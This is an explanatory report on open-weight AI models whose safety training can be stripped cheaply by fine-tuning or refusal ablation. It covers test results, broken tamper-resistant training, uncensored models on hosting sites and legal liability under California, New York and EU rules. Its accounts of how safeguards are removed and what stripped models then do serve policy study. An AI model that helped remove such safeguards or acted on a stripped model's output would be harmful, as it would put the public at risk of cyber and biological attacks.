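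Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. With safeguards in place, most answered fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology. After the safeguards were removed, some answered as many as 95%, with little change in what they knew. WMDP biology scores rose from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, so the safety gap grew with size. A developer that tested only the protected models would have missed this growth, because those models' scores stayed roughly the same as size increased. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning made answers to harmless questions noticeably worse, but removing them by refusal ablation barely affected those answers.

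The measure is crude, because a model that answered the WMDP questions at random and complied with every request would score 0.25 even if it contained no information useful to an attacker. The software also removes safeguards but doesn't try to teach the model new skills, so it won't find the worst case that OpenAI was looking for. Still, it gives a small developer a reasonable first check, and on eight H100 processors it can handle models of up to about 300 billion weights.

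### What the 2026 framework asks for

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, published guidance for developers of the most capable open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before release. It also recommends that auditors have full access to the weights and that developers test other kinds of tampering, such as editing a model or merging it with another. Casper and colleagues had found nothing on any of these precautions in Z.ai's report on GLM-4.5, a 2025 model, so the company now recommends much more than it reported doing for that model.

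The framework sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights. The remaining risk must be broadly acceptable even for versions that other people have stripped of safeguards or fine-tuned for harm.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further precautions, such as staged release, access for approved researchers or hosting the model while the developer considers publishing it.
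- **Red:** the developer suspends release until it has evaluated the model again.

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should enter a more restrictive zone at a lower capability level than a closed one, because its developer cannot add controls later. They also ask developers to consider who could exploit a model, including ordinary users who download a version whose safeguards a professional team has removed.

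The framework is voluntary and asks developers for a "holistic judgment" of capability, likely attackers, the setting where people use the model and society's ability to cope. It sets no fixed test for any of these, so two companies could put the same model in different zones. Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but don't say which zone it belonged in. When Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's safety restrictions, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests, so it seems unlikely to qualify as green unless its cyber skills were themselves an acceptable risk.

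### Releasing in stages

A developer can offer a model through its own servers before deciding whether to publish the weights. This lets it see how people misuse the model and improve the safeguards. Thinking Machines suggests starting with a small group, then opening monitored access to everyone, and stresses that the process need not end in publication. A developer can also let customers fine-tune a model on its servers, as Thinking Machines does with its Tinker service. Customers get much of the benefit of open weights, while the company can still watch for abuse and close accounts. However, customers who chose open weights to keep their data on their own machines would lose that advantage.

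A developer can delay releasing weights and give selected security partners access first, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights before.

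Finding flaws before attackers do is useful, but two weeks is very little time to fix thousands of them, and users then have to install the fixes. Once the weights were released, attackers had the same model as the security partners. A delay is most useful when defenders can finish specific work before it ends, and a developer could release the weights when that work is done instead of on a set date.

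*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an article in the publication Transformer, proposes stricter conditions for more capable systems and suggests that the weights of some future models might be available only to verified users. This would prevent casual misuse, but one verified user could permanently defeat the restriction by leaking a copy.

### Keeping the strongest model back

Companies that publish weights do not have to publish their best ones. When OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, it sold only hosted access to ChatGPT Agent, a more dangerous system that it was already treating as High in biology.

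The protection lasts only until another developer publishes an equally capable model, which for cyber skills now takes four to seven months, according to UK AISI's figures. Defenders can use those months to prepare, as Anthropic intended when it gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to its Mythos Preview model. However, one company cannot extend this period by itself.

A developer can also withhold part of a model. In a split deployment, users run some layers on their own machines and the developer runs the others. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and that nobody knows how much harder this gets for large ones. Each answer also requires repeated communication with the developer's servers, so the model is slower and no longer works offline.

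Developers can also decide earlier on whether to train a dangerous skill at all. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks to get better at finding vulnerabilities, so its hacking ability was not just a by-product of general progress. Thinking Machines suspects that some dangerous abilities don't appear unless a developer trains for them, though it calls this an open question. If it is right, developers could avoid some risks by not trying to improve their models' scores on hacking tests.

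### What a licence can do

A licence can forbid harmful uses or require anyone who shares a modified model to keep the same restrictions. This may influence a company with a reputation and assets to protect, but it won't deter a criminal who is already planning to break more serious rules. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions often disappear when people upload modified versions to hosting sites.

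Many developers don't use their licences to forbid removing safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Thinking Machines released Inkling under the Apache 2.0 licence and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence. Both are standard open-source licences that let people modify and share a work for almost any purpose. They make a model more attractive to businesses, but a developer who uses them gives up a contractual reason to object when somebody removes the model's safeguards.

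Restrictive terms can also hinder safety. According to Casper and colleagues, some major open-weight developers use legal language that obstructs researchers who test safeguards in good faith. A licence that bans removing safeguards would need an exception for such tests, or it could prevent outsiders from finding weaknesses like those in TAR.

### Removing modified models from hosting sites

A hosting site can stop offering a modified model to new users. Stokel-Walker found that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which indicate that somebody has removed the safeguards. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* gives a similar figure of 7,000. These counts are rough, since they miss modified models that aren't tagged and include many that are too weak to be very dangerous.

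Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber use. But in November the same maker still had another GLM-5.3 model on the site with its safeguards removed, and a different user offered one "built for offensive cybersecurity", which its creators said had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and not others.

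Part of the difficulty is deciding what a model is for. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, argues that an unrestricted model is just an "answering machine" that people need not use for harm. Security researchers have legitimate reasons to want one. But that defence is much weaker for a model whose page promotes it for attacks. Hugging Face could remove models promoted this way without banning every uncensored model.

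Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, notes that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed. Taking those models down would mainly stop people who lack the skill or patience to make their own. It would be less effective against copies that had already spread, or against sites with looser rules.

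Developers can look for dangerous versions of their models and report them. This is easy when the uploader keeps the original name and much harder when they hide it. Some researchers put watermarks in the weights to recognise copies, but Casper and colleagues report that sophisticated tampering can defeat even the more robust ones. Researchers can also trace a model's ancestry by comparing its weights with those of other models, but doing this across Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Even when Z.ai can identify a modified GLM-5.3, the model's MIT licence gives the company little ground for objecting to the modification itself, so a removal request would have to rely mainly on the hosting site's rules.

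## Which laws make the original developer answer for a modified model?

Worst-case tests, delayed weight releases and restrictive licences are mostly voluntary. California's SB 1047 would have made some of these precautions compulsory, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The laws California and New York have passed since mainly require developers to publish their safety plans. The European Union has two sets of rules on modified models, one based largely on how much computing the modifier used and the other on how the change affected the product's risks.

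### Who counted as the developer

SB 1047 applied only to very large models. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below that threshold.

Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and the computing cost more than $10 million. At the 2024 price of about $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, that much fine-tuning would have cost roughly $30 million. A state agency could have changed the operation thresholds from 2027, but the dollar thresholds could have risen only with inflation.

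Below those thresholds, the modifier had no duties as a developer. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin presented the $10 million minimum as a protection for open-source developers. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill. In an earlier version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, a state body would have set the fine-tuning threshold from 2027, with no minimum cost. That body could have set the threshold low enough to give small companies the same duties as Meta.

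The minimum removed that danger, but it left the original developer as the only one with duties for nearly every modified copy, as Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, concluded in *Guide to SB 1047*. Nathan Labenz, an AI podcast host, also wanted Newsom to sign the bill but thought $10 million was too high. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*, he said the figure was potentially unfair to Meta and let companies that build applications off too easily.

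### A gap in the definition

Several of the developer's duties extended to each "covered model derivative". The bill listed four kinds:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy modified in some way unrelated to fine-tuning
- a copy combined with other software
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million

The cost condition in the last item looks like a drafting mistake. Read literally, it made a copy fine-tuned for $15 million a derivative but not one fine-tuned for $50, even though cheap fine-tuning is a common way to remove safeguards. The bill's supporters did not read it that way, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model.

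A court might have followed the bill's evident purpose, and some duties didn't depend on this definition anyway. Developers had to explain how their tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications", a term that included fine-tuning and removing safeguards, regardless of how much the changes cost. The bill also applied to harm that the covered model itself "materially enabled", which could include harm from a cheaply modified copy.

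Still, the wording could have produced odd results. Refusal ablation needs no training, so it was probably a modification "unrelated to fine-tuning", which would have made the edited copy a derivative however little the edit cost. If two people had each spent a few dollars removing the same refusals, one by ablation and one by fine-tuning, only the first would clearly have made a derivative.

### From assurance to care

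The bill's demands on developers became weaker as it went through the Legislature. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analysed the March version, under which a developer had to decide before training whether it could reasonably exclude a "hazardous capability", including one that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. If it could not, it had to take further precautions, including placing reasonable requirements on people who made derivative models.

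By July, the bill required the developer to have a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Understanding AI reported that the rules extended to fine-tuned versions. The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation.

The change from assurance to care mattered a great deal for open weights. Assurance concerns the result, and in 2024 no developer could honestly have promised that its refusals would survive fine-tuning. Under a standard of care, which concerns conduct, a developer could show that it had tested modified versions, tried suitable safeguards and held back a model that was too dangerous, even if somebody later found a way round its precautions.

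The bill listed four considerations for judging a developer's care:

- the quality of its safety plan
- how faithfully it followed the plan
- how the plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks

None of these was conclusive. The comparison with other developers could have helped a careless company if its competitors were careless too. For example, none of the 2025 technical reports that Casper and colleagues examined mentioned tamper-resistant training.

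A separate clause prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm. If removing a model's refusals cost $50 and the model could then help somebody kill thousands of people, the developer might have had to keep the weights private even after trying every known safeguard.

How often this would have happened would have depended on what courts considered unreasonable. Understanding AI asked in July whether Meta could defend a release by pointing to its benefits, such as helping companies find weaknesses in their own systems. Mowshowitz thought the later standard of reasonable care allowed developers to weigh costs against benefits.

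### Which harms counted

The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The definition also included similar losses caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if its conduct would be a serious crime for a human, and other comparably grave harms to public safety. The bill would not have covered synthetic child sexual abuse material or most fraud and harassment committed with modified models.

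The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin explained that scattered, obscure virology papers would not fall under this exclusion if only an expert could put them together. This matters for filtered models because they can still use hazardous papers that someone supplies in the prompt.

The developer's own actions also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model to make it highly dangerous. If the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not be responsible. The requirement would therefore have protected a developer whose model added nothing to what attackers already had. OpenAI later used similar reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models.

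Only California's attorney general could sue developers for breaking the bill's safety rules, though employees could go to court over its whistleblower protections. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For any model trained from scratch that the bill covered, the maximum fine for a first violation was therefore at least $10 million. These fines required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, though the attorney general could also seek damages or a court order. The bill voided any contract term that shifted this liability to people in return for using the model, so a developer could not have avoided it by changing its licence.

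### Copies that nobody could shut down

Opponents often said the bill would force developers to install a "kill switch" that could disable models already in other people's products. Representative Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, warned in an August 7 letter that no entrepreneur would build a business on a model that its developer could turn off at any time (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

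Four days later, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, pointed out in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that the shutdown duty applied only while a model was in the developer's possession. The final text supports this, because it defines a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and stopping any models and derivatives "controlled by" the developer. Other duties in the bill did not depend on the developer possessing or controlling the model.

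| Duty in SB 1047 | Did it extend to modified copies outside the developer's control? |
|---|---|
| Be able to shut the model down | No |
| Protect the model from theft and unsafe modification | No |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Not directly |
| Test what modification could do | Yes |
| Take reasonable care to include suitable safeguards | Yes |
| Take reasonable care to make harm traceable to the model | Yes, as far as reasonably possible |
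| Keep the model private if the risk is unreasonable | Yes |

The duties in SB 1047 that applied only to models within the developer's control were mostly about looking after a model. The others concerned decisions a developer makes before release, when it still has a choice. The bill would not have required Meta to recall copies of Llama from strangers' computers, which Meta could not do, but it would have required Meta to consider before release what strangers might do with the model.

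The bill's definition of a reportable safety incident included a critical failure of controls that limit people's ability to modify a model, if the failure demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. If researchers had broken a covered model's tamper-resistant safeguards, as Qi and colleagues later broke TAR, the developer might have had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours.

### How supporters used the research

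Supporters relied most on the finding that safeguards are easy to remove. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Calvin described a scenario in which Meta tests a future "Llama 7" and finds it can easily attack critical infrastructure. Meta trains the model to refuse such requests and publishes the weights. Someone then removes the refusals for very little money and causes a catastrophe. Calvin argued that Meta should not be able to deny all responsibility, because the modification was so foreseeable.

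Calvin stressed that the bill did not make developers liable for every harm their models caused, only for failing to take reasonable care. Calvin also acknowledged that users can get past closed developers' guardrails too. If Llama 7 was as dangerous as Calvin imagined and Meta had no good way to protect it, Meta could have kept the weights on its own servers, so Calvin's argument did not depend on having a safeguard that works.

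TAR offered developers a more attractive option. When Tamirisa and colleagues warned developers about liability, they used the phrase "critical harm", the bill's term for the disasters it was meant to prevent. They also referred to the legal standard of reasonable care, which the bill adopted two weeks after their paper appeared. Knight's (2024) Wired article, *A New Trick Could Block the Misuse of Open Source AI*, covered the paper the day after it appeared.

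On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz told listeners who knew Dan Hendrycks only from the policy debate that Hendrycks was also working on tamper-resistant safeguards. This work, still at an early stage, might let a company like Meta remove harmful behavior in a way that users could not easily undo.

The evidence that people could cheaply remove ordinary refusals was already good in August 2024, and later tests strengthened it. The evidence that developers could prevent this was weaker and came mainly from the TAR paper, whose claims later became more modest. The case for testing modified models before release relied only on the first body of evidence, but the hope that Meta could comply and still publish its most dangerous models also relied on the second.

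### What opponents answered

In her letter, Lofgren called the science of AI safety immature and said the bill relied on tests and standards that did not yet exist. She predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for other people's misuse. She also cited a July 2024 federal report that advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being.

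Wiener replied in a letter that federal standards experts had already published draft guidance, and that legislators who waited for complete clarity would never pass anything. He said little about the prediction that open releases would stop. Calvin took that worry more seriously. He told 80,000 Hours that there were good-faith objections to the bill's treatment of open models, and that developers who published their weights might find it harder to guard against other people's modifications.

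Meta objected to standards that did not exist and to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* predicted that open-source AI near the frontier would gradually be phased out. Understanding AI had argued in July, before the bill moved to a reasonable care standard, that Meta probably couldn't stop people from fine-tuning away its restrictions, so the only way to comply might be not to release the weights.

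Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* compared the bill to a 1984 law making computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm done with their machines. When 80,000 Hours' interviewer raised a similar comparison with car engines, Calvin said that engine makers can be liable if their engines explode in use and they could reasonably have chosen a safer design. The comparison depends on how good the alternative design is. Nobody could have built a 1984 computer that worked for everyone except criminals. For open-weight models, TAR proved not to be a good alternative, but a developer could also filter the training data or publish a weaker model.

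The cost threshold limited how much damage the bill could have done to open releases. Calvin expected models below $100 million to keep improving quickly and conceded that some might be dangerous. The threshold was partly a judgement about what a state could achieve, since Calvin thought no California liability rule could contain a dangerous model that cost $10,000 to make.

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called the veto a setback for oversight of large companies.

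### What California and New York passed instead

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties, which do not all apply to every developer:

- publish a plan for managing serious risks
- publish a report before making a new frontier model available
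- send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency services office
- report critical safety incidents

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analysed a July draft of the bill and explained that it set no particular standard for safety plans. The draft required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks. They could release a model even if doing so would pose such a risk, as long as they published their reasons.

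The draft also banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the final law has a similar rule. California can penalise a developer for falsely claiming that it has tested a model against harmful fine-tuning. But a developer that truthfully reports that it ran no such test may have met its duty to disclose.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes later fine-tuning. But a hobbyist who fine-tunes a frontier model does not become a frontier developer, because the law counts only people who have themselves used, or intend to use, that much computing on the model. The more demanding duties, including the published plan, apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so some open-weight developers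 can avoid them even if their models exceed the computing threshold.

The rules on safety incidents also fit open-weight models poorly. The July draft listed unauthorised modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, and the final law narrowed this to cases that result in death or injury. Removing the safeguards from a model released under the MIT licence might not count as unauthorised, since the licence allows modification.

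New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a proposed version in which harm counted only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, among other conditions. That would have made it harder to blame a developer for an unusual modification by someone else than for a common one such as removing refusals. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to follow SB 53 more closely. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

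Federal policy could still weaken both laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but courts can block state laws and Congress can override them.

### When a modifier becomes the provider in the EU

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to companies that provide general-purpose models. Most providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties.

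This exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such risk. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to attack them, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. The threshold is a tenth of California's. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would have been too small for either SB 1047 or SB 53, but it was trained with almost four times as many operations as the EU threshold.

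A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can comply. Its safety chapter calls for safeguards robust enough for the way a company releases its model, and lists fine-tuning attacks among the threats they may have to withstand. This comes closer than SB 53 to calling for tamper resistance. But no published method would let a developer of an open-weight model meet a strict version of this standard, so the code's effect on such developers depends largely on how strictly the European Commission interprets it.

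Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If the company doesn't know the original figure, it can use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The one-third rule is only an indicator of the underlying test, which is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

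### How far below the thresholds attackers stay

In the largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues tested, restoring the ability that filtering had removed took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. SB 1047's threshold for a modifier was more than a million times higher:

(3 × 10²⁵) ÷ (2.4 × 10¹⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁶

The attack cost up to about $79, while the bill's minimum was $10 million. If the same rule had applied to this model, the person who undid the filtering would have had no duties as a developer, and the original developer would have kept all its duties.

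The protein model had only three billion weights and was far too small for SB 1047 to cover, so the comparison exaggerates the gap for the models that the bill was about. A rough calculation for a larger model gives a better idea. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a model with 690 billion weights on the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used, and every weight takes part in processing every token:

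6 × (6.9 × 10¹¹ weights) × (3.05 × 10⁸ tokens) ≈ 1.3 × 10²¹ operations

This is about 24,000 times below the threshold. A larger model might need more data, but the attacker would have to use about 7.2 trillion tokens to reach 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Training the same model from scratch with 10²⁶ operations would take about 24 trillion. Anyone who crossed the threshold would therefore be doing something closer to pretraining than to removing a safeguard. Even the attacker OpenAI imagines, who has a million dollars for computing, could buy only about 10²⁴ operations at the 2024 price.

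The EU's threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original model, so it scales with the model, but the result is much the same. O'Brien and colleagues used 3.14 × 10²² operations to train each of their models, which puts the threshold at about 10²². Their 10,000-step attack took roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/800 of that. Their models were too small for the EU's rules on general-purpose models to matter much in practice, but the ratio shows how far below the threshold an attacker can stay.

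| Rule | When a modifier takes on a developer's duties |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, costing more than $10 million |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations of the modifier's own |
| EU guidelines | More than a third of the original training computing, as a rough guide |

These comparisons show that a compute threshold will almost never transfer a developer's duties to someone who strips out a safeguard. They are much weaker evidence about who is to blame. SB 1047 left other laws in place, so an attacker who caused a disaster with a $79 modification could still have gone to prison. The original developer would have been liable under the bill only if it had broken one of its own duties. The protein experiment measured how well a model predicted viral sequences, which is far short of making a weapon.

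Legislators could not solve the problem just by setting a much lower threshold. A threshold of 10¹⁹ operations would catch the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models, but it would also catch a company that fine-tuned a similar model on 300 million tokens of its own customer service records. The two jobs need the same amount of computing but differ in their data and purpose, which a count of operations cannot measure.

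### Product liability from December 9

The AI Act provides for fines but does not itself give injured people a right to compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does, and it explicitly treats software as a product. It makes manufacturers pay for death, injury, damaged property and lost data caused by defective products, and the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

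Free and open-source software is exempt only if the developer produces or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a small model should be exempt. A company that gives away weights to win customers for its paid services is less certain to be exempt, and courts will probably have to decide whether such a release counts as commercial. A business that builds an exempt model into a product it sells can be liable for the model's defects, even though the model's developer is not.

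The directive has no computing threshold for modifiers. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it commercially counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules don't settle what "substantial" means, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. A $50 fine-tune could meet this test if it made a cautious chatbot help with attacks.

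The condition about foresight could disadvantage developers that test their open-weight models. A developer that runs a worst-case fine-tuning test will probably write in its risk assessment that people can remove the model's refusals. It may then find it harder to argue that a model without those refusals is a substantially modified product for which somebody else is responsible. A developer that never considered the possibility might have a better argument on this point, although courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable uses when they decide whether the original product was defective.

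People who upload uncensored models for free, as many do on Hugging Face, may not be supplying them commercially, so they may not count as manufacturers. The original developer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. An injured person would then have to argue that the model was already defective at release because its safeguards were so easy to remove. If that argument failed, they might be left with an ordinary negligence claim.

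## Would a court hold the original developer liable?

An American court could hold the original developer liable, but the injured person would have to win several separate arguments, and safeguards research strengthens some of them and weakens others. Most such cases would depend on negligence, the part of tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) that deals with careless conduct. Negligence law applies even where no legislature has passed anything like SB 1047. Judges in each state have developed their own version of it, and the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, sets out the common rules in its Restatements of Torts. Courts often follow the Restatements, although they are not law.

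In a hypothetical case, a company publishes the weights of a model that is good at finding security flaws, after training it to refuse to help with attacks. A stranger spends $50 on fine-tuning to remove the refusals, then uses the model to write malware that shuts down a hospital's computers. A patient dies because treatment is delayed. Nobody can find the stranger, so the patient's family sues the company. The family must show that the company owed the patient a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused the death. The family must also persuade the court that the stranger's crime does not excuse the company.

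Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, lists early suits against the general-purpose model developers Character Technologies, OpenAI and xAI. These suits concern chatbots that the companies run themselves, so they give little guidance on liability for a model that a stranger has altered. Guidance may also come slowly because most such disputes end without a ruling. Character had agreed by January 2026 to settle the best-known of these cases, and van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment. Lawyers therefore have to argue largely from general principles and from older cases about other dangerous things.

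### Did the company owe the patient a duty?

Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The patient therefore did not need to be the company's customer. This limits how far an open-source licence can protect a developer. The MIT licence's disclaimer of liability may bind the person who downloads the model, but the patient never agreed to it.

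Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that giving the model away does not remove the duty either. Choi compares the belief that open-source developers are immune from liability to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits. In Choi's view, donating code to the public may be generous and useful, but the usual reasons for requiring care still apply. Ramakrishnan also rejects the view, which he finds among some people in the industry, that developers should have no liability at all when others misuse or modify their models.

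A judge can still decide, for reasons of public policy, that a whole class of defendants owes no duty, and end the case before a jury hears it. The Restatement's example is car dealers, whom courts have not required to check that their customers have driving licences. Ramakrishnan thinks judges may need to rule similarly on general-purpose models, because developers who faced a lawsuit over every possible misuse might hold back useful abilities. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner goes on to steal cryptocurrency, and finds it implausible that the developer should pay simply for releasing the model. The family in the hospital case has a better argument, since the company knew its model had a specific dangerous skill and had trained it to refuse requests to use that skill.

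Liability also depends on the type of injury. Negligence law mainly protects people against physical injury and property damage, and covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. A death clearly qualifies. But someone who loses their savings to a scam written with a modified model, or who is distressed by a faked image, might have no negligence claim against the developer, even though such harms are probably much more common than deaths.

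### What does reasonable care require?

Tamirisa and colleagues argue in the introduction to the TAR paper that developers must take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. If malicious people can easily customise a model to cause critical harm, they write, its developer "may inadvertently violate reasonable care standards" and become liable under existing law. They are right that a developer can be negligent without intending harm. But the ease of customisation mainly shows that the developer should have foreseen the danger. To prove a breach, a plaintiff must also show that the developer should have acted differently.

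TAR was meant to be a precaution developers could take, but it did not work well enough. The family therefore needs to name another, such as filtering the training data, testing a fine-tuned copy or keeping the weights private. Qi and colleagues, who broke TAR, note that others have made the negligence argument, and they think it could put growing pressure on developers to adopt durable safeguards. But their results make it harder to say which safeguard a careful developer should have adopted.

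The best-known test of whether a precaution was worth taking comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

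When a precaution reduces the danger without removing it, P is the reduction in probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $2 million, that a disaster would do $1 billion of harm, and that its probability without the safeguard is 1%. If the safeguard cuts the probability to 0.9%, the expected saving is:

(0.010 − 0.009) × $1 billion = $1 million

This is less than the safeguard costs, so reasonable care does not require it. If the safeguard cuts the probability to 0.5%, the saving is $5 million and reasonable care requires it. The saving equals the cost if the safeguard cuts the probability to 0.8%.

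Safeguards research could supply some of these numbers, but most of it does not measure how many would-be attackers a safeguard would deter, which a court would want to know. Results given in training steps are little help in estimating that. The research is more informative about the burden, which includes what honest users lose as well as what the developer spends. If the kind of damage TAR does to a model's general ability cost users $20 million in the invented example, the burden would rise to $22 million, and reasonable care would not require the safeguard even if it halved the risk. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* looks much cheaper, though its benefit is uncertain because an attacker with the right documents may be able to undo it.

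The decision to publish the weights can also be careless. Suppose keeping them private would remove the 1% risk but cost the public $50 million in lost benefits. The expected saving is only $10 million, so publishing is reasonable. If the possible harm were $10 billion, the expected saving would be $100 million and publishing would be careless. A developer therefore does not win just by proving that no safeguard would have worked. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about models that behave dangerously without any tampering. He writes that developers who defended releasing such a model by saying they had been unable to reduce the danger would invite punitive damages, which are extra sums meant to punish.

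A dangerous model's benefits can also be large enough to justify releasing it. Ramakrishnan suggests that once many models can carry out destructive cyberattacks, it may often be desirable to publish another, because it could help defenders more than attackers. Courts rarely use real figures to weigh risks against benefits. California's standard instructions tell jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation, and two juries could easily disagree about a model whose dangers and benefits nobody can measure well.

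### When the whole industry skips a precaution

The company in the hospital case might answer that its competitors did no more than it did, and their 2025 technical reports would support that answer on tamper-resistant training. Industry custom is important evidence in a negligence case. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) explain in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a guide from the research organisation RAND, that if most companies take a precaution, courts will typically treat omitting it as strong evidence of negligence.

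But following custom is not a complete defence, as Hand explained in *The T.J. Hooper* in 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank the barges. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the storm warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court held the owners of these two liable anyway, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

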